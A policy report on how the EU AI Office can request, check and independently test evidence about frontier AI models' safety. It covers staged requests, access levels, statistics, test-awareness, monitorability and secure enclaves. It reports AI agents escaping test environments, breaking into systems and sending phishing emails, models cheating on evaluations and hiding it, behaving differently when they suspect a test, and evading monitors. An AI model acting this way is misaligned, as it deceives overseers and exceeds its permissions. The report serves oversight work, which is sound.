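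The regulator would rarely need the source code. Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI, set out on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, national authorities get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data where they need it. They get the source code only if it is necessary to judge conformity and checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Device regulators could follow the same order under their own laws if the Act's high-risk rules end up not applying directly to medical devices.

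A model with strong cyberattack skills fails the condition about harm, and Astra also sets off most of the triggers. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, older OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, and AISI's results conflicted with the launch post. A regulator can accept OpenAI's statement that the model is good at hacking, since an error there would only make the regulator more cautious. But a summary is not enough to establish that the filters stop attackers or that the company notices when they fail. For those claims, the regulator needs the results of skilled attacks on the product as customers get it, samples of the traffic the filters blocked and allowed, the incident logs, and its own access to the model.

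The Code lets a developer send its full model report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. With a hacking model, attackers may learn the most during those three weeks, so the AI Office should ask for the evidence on safeguards by the day of release.

### The case against demanding everything

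Even if underlying evidence is better than a summary, the AI Office's safety unit, with its 40-odd staff, couldn't read all of it from every developer. Reviewing Anthropic's 141,006 hacking test runs would take one person about 12 working years, even at an optimistic ten minutes each. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter wanted a unit of about 100, assuming that only 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models will pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

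Delay can cost more than the review. If a false alarm holds up a major release and costs 1,000 units instead of the 20 assumed above, the break-even loss rises from 172 to about 1,810. Collecting data without reading it can also do harm. If an accident happens after a developer's files have been in Brussels for a year, the developer can point out that the regulator had everything and raised no objection.

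These are good reasons to demand evidence in stages. An instruction to preserve records imposes little burden, and the regulator can send it to every developer at once. It can then ask for whatever the summary left out, then for transcripts and grading files, and then for the model, stopping when nothing it might find would change its decision. The AI Office has already done something similar with training data. According to Mondaq, in August 2026 it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries nor taken part in its informal talks.

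Requesting evidence in stages also has drawbacks. Each round can take weeks while the product is on sale, and the developer learns from each question what the regulator is worried about. For a model like Astra, the regulator should ask for the transcripts, the logs and access to the model together, then review the material in stages, starting with the runs that the developer's own graders marked as failures or refusals.

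## Requesting documents and records

The AI Office first used its power to demand documents in late August 2026. By early December it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic two rounds of questions and was assessing the answers, but had not opened formal proceedings against either company.

### The August requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the requests on 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because the 29th was a Saturday and a Commission spokesman had made the requests public by 26 August, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

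Borak reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Mondaq give that number only for the requests about copyright and training data. The safety questions seem to have gone to a smaller group, which included developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every developer received them, because the AI Office had already been in close contact with some for months. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that in October she named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and mentioned several Chinese companies.

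In its safety questions, the AI Office asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, and whether models run in environments they can't break out of. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the developer risks a fine for not answering only after that second request. No second request was needed. In November, eleven weeks after the AI Office sent the requests, Virkkunen said that all the companies had replied and that the office was still analysing the replies.

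### The questions about the break-ins

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their summer incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites an October Euronews report that the AI Office had judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Whether an answer is voluntary or formal could matter later, because only inadequate formal replies would let the AI Office evaluate a model for compliance.

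The Commission sent more specific questions on Friday 6 November. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who date the questions about the break-ins to October, but Virkkunen gave the November date on the record. KultureGeek counts two requests to each company, which fits requests in August and November.

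The replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision slipped. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was still assessing them on 6 December.

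Bloomberg's sources also said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is a stronger legal basis than the argument that a model enters the EU market by escaping, because it relies on the duty to assess risks that stem from development. The AI Office would then need the risk assessments the companies wrote before the tests more than an account of the attacks.

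### What a developer's own reports leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic seem not to have hidden the two best-known incidents from the Commission. At the end of July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to a report that Euronext carried. When Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, she was probably thinking of other cases. She also said that other companies had had incidents.

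A regulator that depends on developers' reports can miss an incident because the developer knows about it but doesn't report it, as the Commission says happened with OpenAI and RubyGems. It can also miss one because the developer doesn't know about it, as was the case with Anthropic for months. Fines can discourage developers from withholding reports, but they do little when the developer is unaware of the incident.

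A regulator that asks "how many incidents were there?" therefore gets the number that the company found and considered reportable. If the AI Office had asked Anthropic this in August, the honest answer would have been three, because the company hadn't yet found the set of transcripts containing the fourth. Regulators can learn more by also asking which records the company searched, for which dates, by what method, how many cases a person then read, and which records it left out. Anthropic's list of omitted records might have led someone to the missing set.

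In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, 420 scientists (2026) propose an international body that would record containment failures and eventually make them public. These records would let regulators compare developers, and a developer that reported nothing while its rivals reported dozens of cases would stand out. But the body would record only failures that somebody had noticed.

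### A model request for one claim

Suppose a developer reports that its "safeguards block nearly all misuse", and the AI Office learns that this claim is based on the safeguards blocking 990 of 1,000 harmful prompts. The Office's request would cite Article 91, state that its purpose is to check whether the developer is meeting its duty to reduce systemic risk, and set a deadline. It would first ask the developer to define "misuse" and say what the 99% is a percentage of, and then ask for seven things.

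1. The test set, with the author and date of every prompt, and whether the people who built the filters had seen it. Perhaps 800 of the prompts are blunt requests that the filters always catch. The ten failures would then all come from the 200 disguised ones, where the block rate is 95%, and a real attacker would use the disguised kind.
2. Full transcripts of all 1,000 attempts, including the filters' decisions and the settings. At ten minutes each, one person could read them in about a month. They could show that some "blocked" prompts failed for other reasons, for example because the model misunderstood the question or the connection dropped.
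3. The scoring rules, including the instructions to any AI grader and every score that someone changed by hand. A filter may cut an answer off after the model has already given the useful part. If the developer counted 40 such cases as blocks, the true rate is 95%.
4. Failed and abandoned runs, with dates and the reason each one stopped. The developer may have adjusted the filters on these same prompts until the score looked good, or ended an outside team's attack early because it was succeeding. The published figure would be the same either way.
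5. The version history of the model and its filters since the test, with a list of any traffic that skips the filters. The developer may have loosened a filter after customers complained about refusals. A list of exempt traffic would have revealed Anthropic's contractor chats.
6. Internal dissent, meaning written objections from the people who ran the tests or reviewed the release, and the replies. Someone may have pointed out an attack that works and isn't in the test set.
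7. The incident log, with every known case of misuse that got through and how the company found out. If users, victims or the police discovered eight cases out of ten, the company's own monitoring is probably missing many more.

The version history is only as reliable as the records the testers kept. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should leave a record. If a tester discovers three months later that it set up the environment wrongly, its customers need to be able to find out which of their runs were affected. A regulator can get these records only if the developer required its testers to keep them, so the AI Office should ask about the contracts too.

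Developers will probably resist the request for records of internal dissent the most, and they have a fair argument. Staff who expect officials to read their objections may stop writing them down, which would make the company less safe and leave the AI Office without those records. Asking for the formal comments in the release review, instead of everyone's chat messages, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

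The request should also require an index that links each document to the question it answers, and a list of anything the developer withheld, with reasons. Developers are likely to withhold less if they have to justify each omission. Le Fil IA's *Le Parlement britannique exige la version non expurgée du rapport de sécurité* (2026), which summarises an article in The Decoder, describes a British request that handled withheld material well. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about METR's heavily redacted report on the company's AI research, and asked for the full version and an explanation by 4 December.

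### Checking that the records are complete and genuine

A test run leaves traces in the scheduler that assigned it a computer, the bill for computing time, the transcript store, the filters' log and the grader's output. Anyone hiding an embarrassing run would have to remove it from all of them. If the scheduler started 5,200 runs and the developer hands over 5,000 transcripts, the developer has to account for the other 200. Most may have crashed, but then there should be error messages.

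All of these logs belong to the developer, so records that someone else holds are better evidence. SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from the intrusion into its systems, and the AI Office could compare those with OpenAI's account. It could also compare developers' replies with each other. Irregular, which built the tests in which Claude models reached real companies, also ran tests for OpenAI. It later said that its customers' public disclosures all stemmed from the same fault in one scenario. If one customer mentioned the fault and another didn't, the AI Office could follow up with the one that left it out.

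Random sampling works only if officials draw the sample themselves, and from the right list. If they pick 75 transcripts from the developer's archive and check them against the scheduler, they can find invented or altered transcripts but not missing ones. To find missing transcripts, they should pick 75 run numbers from the scheduler and ask for the matching transcripts. If one run in 25 has no transcript, the chance that all 75 turn up is 0.96 to the 75th power, or about 5%.

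To guard against later editing, the developer can send the AI Office a hash of each file as soon as the request arrives. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing a single letter in the file changes the string. Officials can then ask for any file months later, recompute its hash and check it against the original. A match doesn't prove that the file was accurate when the developer sent the hash.

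Interviews help most when the official chooses whom to interview and which record to discuss. An engineer who ran a test can open the chosen run and explain it line by line, and a second engineer can do the same separately. The AI Office has no express power to question a developer's staff about a model, but according to Mondaq, it can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates an AI system that a developer has built on its own model. ChatGPT is one such system, but the power is for checking compliance with the rules on systems, so OpenAI could object if officials used it to ask about tests of the underlying model.

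In a voluntary interview, the company may choose who is interviewed. Under the outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November, the company will choose which staff Apollo Research can speak with, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If the AI Office gets the same terms, it should at least ask for the names of everyone who worked on the test and note who is unavailable.

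Some people will talk to regulators only if the company doesn't find out. The AI Office has a whistleblower tool for staff, contractors and others who work with developers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains that these people can report anonymously, in any EU language, through a secure inbox where officials can ask follow-up questions. The AI Office's other two channels, for the general public and for companies that build products on someone else's model, aren't anonymous.

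The inbox can also help the AI Office decide what to request. An insider can tell the office that a spreadsheet of failed attacks exists and what it is called. If the office then asked for that spreadsheet alone, the company could work out who had reported it, especially if only six people had ever opened the file. Asking for every results file from that month would be safer. The tool offers anonymity, but a detailed report can still identify its author.

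To fine a company for a false or incomplete answer, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A signed statement makes this easier. If a named executive confirms that the archive contains every run between two dates, and the scheduler shows otherwise, the company can't easily claim it misunderstood the question. The statement should also name whoever did the search, because an executive who signs without asking anyone may honestly believe something false.

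### How requests fail

A developer can answer an overly broad request with a general description instead of records. If the AI Office asks OpenAI to describe how it keeps Astra safe, OpenAI can answer truthfully by rewriting its system card. The easiest way to spot this is to check the dates. If the company wrote every document in the reply after the request arrived, the AI Office has received no existing records. A developer may also object that officials haven't explained why they need so much, and spend weeks negotiating the scope. The first August questions were fairly general, which makes sense for a first letter to several companies, but they couldn't have produced a count of incidents. The November questions were narrower.

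A request that is too narrow gets an accurate answer of little use. Virkkunen and much of the press have described the incidents as agents "escaping" from their tests. That fits the Hugging Face case, where the models used an unknown software flaw to get out, but not the tests that Irregular built, where the internet connection was already open. A company asked to list every escape could leave out the Irregular incidents in good faith. A company asked which incidents affected organisations in the EU could also give an incomplete answer, because it may not have identified all the victims. Officials should be suspicious of a bare "none" and ask what the company searched. They may learn that a request was too narrow only when a newspaper reports something that fell just outside its wording.

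The third way to fail is to receive too much material. This can happen without bad faith. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion at OpenAI had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A developer could also bury evidence this way on purpose. The signs are a large delivery with no index, many duplicates, scanned pages that a computer can't search, and transcripts without run numbers. Another sign is that the AI Office's staff still can't say after two weeks which file answers which question.

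The AI Office can refuse to accept such a delivery as an answer until the developer supplies the index. It will still need software to read the rest, and it can measure how much the software misses. For example, officials could mix in 50 transcripts they already know are bad. If the software finds 40 of them along with 20 new ones, it is catching about 80%, so the archive probably contains about 25 new ones. The planted transcripts have to be as hard to recognise as the real ones, or the estimate will be too low.

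## Testing the model directly

When a regulator runs a model itself, it gets evidence that the developer never handled. The AI Office gained the legal right to do this in August 2026, and by September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. How much a regulator can learn this way depends largely on how much access it has to the model's internals.

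### Three levels of access

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for outside evaluators.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), or black-box access, evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers. They get much more than customers do, including the raw chain of thought, a helpful-only version of the model, and the ability to turn the filters on and off. The developer tells them little about its own tests, perhaps only whether its results conflict with the evaluators'. OpenAI once gave METR this kind of assurance.

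At AL2, or grey-box access, evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. They can see the filters' response to each prompt and the model's log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. The developer describes its test methods in detail.

At AL3, or white-box access, evaluators can read and change the model's internal activity while it works, and test the filters separately from the model. They also get the developer's full internal reports and transcripts. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3.

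The table below is an inference from the tools at each level.

| Level | Claims evaluators can check | Claims that mostly stay open |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "The model can do this"; "it fails less than 1% of the time on prompts like these" | "The model can't do this," if it might be holding back |
| AL2 | "The model can't do this," with more confidence, because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss | "The model behaves the same when nobody is testing it" |
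| AL3 | "The model behaves the same when nobody is testing it," in part | "The model has no hidden objective" |

Suppose a model gets 60% on a biology test and the developer says the model doesn't know enough to do better. Evaluators with AL2 access could train it on a few hundred similar questions and test it on new ones. If the score rises to 85%, the model probably knew much of the material already, since so little training is unlikely to have taught it that much biology.

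Log-probabilities help evaluators detect rare answers. If a model gives a forbidden one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts, evaluators might need 30,000 attempts to find it by sampling, but they can read its probability from a single query. This doesn't work for long answers, because a model can word the same dangerous instructions in many different ways.

The EU Code of Practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. It does mention "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a step change or when the release decision depends on the result.

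The researchers think leading developers could offer AL2 today, which seems right because companies had already given outsiders supervised fine-tuning, log-probabilities and details of their filters, though not all at once. They found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model. Their mapping of the access levels to the Code is their own interpretation, and they warn that meeting one of its standards may not be enough to comply. The AI Office can legally ask for as much access as a developer's employees have, so it can choose among the levels.

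### Writing the test plan

Whether to test with the safeguards on or off depends on the claim being tested, but a regulator with the resources to do both should run the same prompts each way. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 prompts with its filters on. If it gives 300 with the filters off, the filters stop 93% of the harmful answers, and the product's safety depends heavily on them. If it gives 25, the filters stop only 5, and most of the safety comes from the model's own training. The developer would report a 2% rate of harmful answers in both cases.

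Testing without filters can be dangerous. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions that UK AISI found in its July cyber evaluation, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. In the worst case, the model invented identities and sent phishing emails to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber tests. Before resuming most of its work about two months later, it tightened internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered the design of its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Any regulator running similar tests needs the same precautions.

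If customers can fine-tune the model or download its weights, the regulator should fine-tune it too, because attackers will. Otherwise, fine-tuning still helps to find the limits of the model's ability, but the result doesn't measure how often the product fails. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend comparing a model's safety before and after fine-tuning.

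Evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, according to Charnock and colleagues. Limits on computing can be just as restrictive. A cyber test with 400 runs of ten hours each takes 4,000 hours, which is about eight days with 20 runs at once, or more than a month if the connection allows only five.

The regulator should first repeat a small part of the developer's test, because if it can't get the same result from the same questions, it can't compare its other results with the developer's. It should spend most of its budget on new questions, which the developer can't have used to train the model or adjust the filters. It should write down the number of runs and the scoring rule in advance, or the developer could accuse it of picking the results it wanted.

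Developers may try to restrict the tools that evaluators use. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily required UK AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning of OpenAI's models. AISI said that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and that models from one family may share blind spots. The AI Office should insist on choosing its own graders.

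### When the regulator gets a different result

Suppose a developer reports 20 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts, or 2%, and the regulator finds 20 in 400, or 5%. To check whether this could be chance, assume that the true rate is the same in both tests. The best estimate of it is then 40 in 1,400, or 2.86%, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.0286 × 0.9714 × (1/1000 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.0099

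The observed difference is 3 percentage points, or about 3.0 standard errors (z). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 400 comparisons. The true difference could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 5.3 percentage points, so the regulator knows that the rates differ but not by how much. If it had run only 100 attempts and found five harmful answers, z would have been 1.9, just short of the usual cut-off of 1.96.

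This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If both testers tried each prompt ten times, and answers to the same prompt were correlated at 0.2, z would fall to about 1.8. The regulator should therefore check whether its 20 harmful answers came from 20 prompts or two.

If the difference survives this check, there are several possible explanations:

| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
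| The graders define "harmful" differently | Have both graders score all 1,400 answers |
| The regulator's prompts are harder | Run the developer's prompts on the regulator's copy |
| The version, filters or other settings differ | Compare the configuration files, then change one setting at a time |
| The model recognised the developer's test | Read the transcripts, and test with deeper access |
| The developer adjusted the filters until they passed its own prompts | Write new prompts of the same kind and difficulty |
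| The developer left out bad runs, or reported the best of several versions | Compare the transcripts with the scheduler's list of runs, and ask for dated results for every version |

The first four explanations involve no wrongdoing by the developer. The regulator should check the graders first, because that requires no new runs. If the regulator's grader finds 50 harmful answers among the developer's 1,000, the difference in grading explains the whole gap, and the two sides can debate how to define a harmful answer.

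If the grading isn't the cause, the regulator should run the developer's prompts itself. A result near 5% would suggest that the difference comes from the version, the settings or missing runs. A result near 2% would mean the developer's number is accurate for its own prompts. The regulator should then write new prompts that closely imitate the developer's. If the model fails on 5% of those, the developer has probably fitted its safeguards to its test. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers fix the failures they see, but the 2% is still misleading.

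Cheating can also cause a gap in tests of ability. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that UK AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating, for example by looking up answers online. A tester who gives a model internet access may therefore get a higher score than one who doesn't. Testers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated, because the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. UK AISI treats the cheating rates it detected as lower bounds, since its monitor may have missed some cases.

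### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a problem because a regulator wants to know how a model behaves in use, and it can only observe how the model behaves in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of tests, the regulator will measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If the model suspects a test in only 10% of real use, it will misbehave in 9.1% of real use. More test runs would only make the 2.8% rate found in testing more precise.

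Models suspect a test more often during evaluations than during real use. In an OpenAI study reported by Exame, six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real coding sessions. Making tests more realistic helps only partly. Models couldn't reliably tell a test environment built by UK AISI from real use, but when asked, they could still distinguish tests of their alignment from ordinary work by the task itself.

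Evaluators can read the chain of thought for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, but a model may suspect this without writing it down. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, published by Apollo Research with the auditing institute AVERI in May 2026, cites Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview. About 0.8% of the time, the model wrote that it might be in a test, while 6.5% of the time, Anthropic's tools for reading its internal activity found signs that it suspected one.

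Even an exact count of how often a model suspects it is being tested wouldn't show whether the suspicion changes its behaviour. To find that out, testers have to alter the model's belief and measure the effect. Apollo and OpenAI did this by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both changes were in the expected direction, which is good evidence that the belief itself affected the model's behaviour.

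Outsiders can't make such edits with ordinary black-box access. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to, at a minimum, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's internal activity. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, its outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, outside evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

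Charnock and colleagues disagree with Apollo about what already counts as the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues put full access to internal activity in AL3, beyond current practice, while Apollo thinks evaluators looking for deception need it now. Apollo tests models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from its own proposal, but its argument is sound for claims about deception and hidden goals. AL1 is enough for a question like whether a shopping assistant insults its customers. The AI Office could settle the disagreement by defining "state of the art" in guidelines, as Apollo suggests.

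Deeper access doesn't guarantee an answer about how a model behaves, though. Anthropic has full access to Mythos 5.2, and its system card ties awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The AI Office could ask Anthropic for the size of that effect, or use white-box access to measure it.

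### Harder to monitor

Transcripts are also becoming less informative. UK AISI calls a model "monitorable" to the extent that others can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

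One reason is that models need to write less down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was problems that would take about six minutes. AISI also found that, when told to, recent models can better control what their reasoning reveals, and that they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. It didn't measure how often models do this in ordinary use. Monitoring still works best when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

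Reading a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. In one AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's violations and missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions. When it also saw the full reasoning, it missed 51%, according to Exame. OpenAI's system card doesn't include an explanation or the number of records, so the result may not hold elsewhere. But a regulator that uses a model to read transcripts should run it both with and without the reasoning, and have people read some of the cases where the two runs disagree.

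### Checking that the product is the model that was tested

A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of filters, instructions and tools. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration of Mythos ENISA was testing, although Anthropic had also released Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. Without that information, it is unclear which product ENISA's findings describe.

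Before testing, the regulator should record the exact model version, the filters, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tools and the reasoning effort. The developer should agree in writing to keep that version available and unchanged until the tests end. During a long evaluation before release, the developer may keep changing the model while outsiders test an old version.

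The regulator can check whether the product on sale matches the version it tested by comparing their answers to repeated questions, since models answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. It asks the tested version 50 either/or questions with no right answer, such as "heads or tails?", 100 times each, and records how often each answer comes up. Later it buys ordinary accounts and asks the same questions. For each question, it calculates z as in the comparison above and squares it. If nothing has changed, the 50 squares should total about 50, and the total will exceed 67.5 only about one time in 20. If the product's rates have all shifted by five percentage points, too little to notice on any one question, the total will average about 75.

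The regulator should first compare two samples of answers from the tested version, taken on different days, to see how much they vary when the model hasn't changed. It should also match the settings, because a different system prompt can shift the answers even if the model is the same. A mismatch is a reason to ask the developer what changed, but it doesn't show that the product is less safe. The models may differ even if their answers match, because a developer could retrain a model on one narrow topic without affecting how it answers "heads or tails?". Cryptographic methods might one day give stronger proof that the models are identical.

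To check the filters, the regulator should send the product some of the harmful prompts from the original test. The accounts shouldn't be traceable to the regulator, or the developer could treat them differently. The regulator should also buy access through every channel, because the app, the API and a cloud reseller may use different filters. It should repeat the check after each major update.

### Staff and skills

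Published figures for the size of the AI Office's safety team differ slightly. Agence Europe's figure of over 40 comes from Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, gives 37 officials. Growth is unlikely to explain the difference, because all three describe the period before enforcement began on 2 August. Virkkunen counted "staff members", which may include temporary or support staff that the other counts leave out. A team of about 40, including 36 or 37 officials, would fit all three.

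AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the AI Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" to monitor AI companies. These people were probably either already counted in the 140 that Virkkunen reported or still to be hired. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, published just after enforcement began, reports that the whole office has about 145 people, too few to include 38 recent arrivals on top of the 140. It also cites an estimate that the work will probably require more than 150.

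Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names early recruits from Oxford, the think tank RAND, Google, and UK AISI. But the unit had no permanent head until the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a longtime EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience. The AI Office still had no lead scientific adviser when *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported his appointment that December. Dagens PS blames slow recruitment largely on the EU's rigid pay scales, which can't match what AI companies offer.

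A cybersecurity background helps a regulator test a model's hacking ability and keep the tests contained. The regulator also needs biologists who can write and grade dangerous questions, engineers who can fine-tune a very large model, and statisticians. For AL3, it needs people who can interpret a model's internal activity, and most of them probably work for the companies the regulator oversees.

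Suppose ten of the 40 can run tests themselves, and a full evaluation takes two people 20 working days for each of the Code's four main risks. Each model would then take 160 days of staff time. At about 220 working days a year per person, the ten could evaluate 13 or 14 models a year, with no time left to check products after updates or investigate incidents. ENISA provides support, and the AI Office also uses outside evaluators, but someone on its own staff has to know enough to notice when a contractor has tested the wrong version.

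## Checking evidence without exposing trade secrets

The AI Office can ask for a model's weights and internal logs, but developers have good reason not to want to give it copies. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, give the example of Meta, which sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023 with too little protection. The whole model, including its weights, was then shared on BitTorrent, and nobody could recall it. Training methods and test records are sensitive too, because they would help a rival build a similar model.

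The regulator also has secrets to protect. When it tests a model through the developer's API, the developer receives the questions in readable form. Even a developer that promises not to keep them may accidentally include them in its training data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. The developer can also infer the regulator's concerns from what the regulator examines, which is why the AI Office may require the developer to switch off logging. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the problem of protecting both sides "mutual privacy".

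### Legal duties of confidentiality

EU law mainly protects the developer. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The European Commission's implementing regulation extends these duties to the outside experts the Commission appoints for evaluations. The Commission must assess an expert's information security before appointing them, and can dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets.

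Confidentiality is harder to keep when the Commission uses one company's documents in a case against another. If it relied on Anthropic's records in a case against OpenAI, for example, OpenAI's right to defend itself means that a few named outside lawyers and experts could normally read the records in full, perhaps only at the Commission's premises. OpenAI's own staff could not. If one of those lawyers took a job with OpenAI or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, the lawyer and OpenAI would have to tell the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside lawyers.

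These rules work only if people follow them, and they don't stop a hacker who gets into the AI Office's computers. They also don't protect the regulator's test questions from the developer.

### Reading rooms, remote queries and neutral facilities

In a supervised reading room, officials read documents on a locked computer and leave with notes that the developer has checked for secrets. They have to trust that the developer has put the right documents on the computer. They usually can't run their own software on the files, so the work is slow, as it was for the researchers who read GlaxoSmithKline's forms one page at a time. Officials should at least leave with a hash of every file they read, so that if the developer hands over the file later, they can check that nobody has changed it.

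With remote queries, officials send a question or a short program to the developer's servers and get back only the answer. They might ask how many test runs included a model contacting an outside address. This suits archives too large for people to read, such as the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned. But the developer sees every query and controls the software and the data, so a query could miss part of the archive without the officials noticing. They can test for this by asking a question whose answer they already know. For example, a search of OpenAI's logs for the Hugging Face intrusion should find the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered.

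In a neutral facility, a third party such as a national laboratory receives the weights from the developer and the questions from the regulator, runs the test, reports the result and wipes its machines. The developer and the regulator don't have to trust each other, but both have to trust the third party, which becomes an attractive target for thieves. Developers have been unwilling to hand over their weights this way. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator readable copies of frontier weights in order to keep the evaluator's questions secret.

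### Hardware enclaves

An enclave is a protected area of a chip that encrypts its memory, so that even the company that owns the computer can't read what is inside. Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one to run a test that neither could run alone:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it with software that both sides can inspect. That side can switch the machine off, but has no other special power over it.
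2. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that comes from the chip's manufacture. This is attestation. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted until they are inside the enclave.
4. Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run. Either can black out parts that contain trade secrets, as long as the software guarantees that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
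5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

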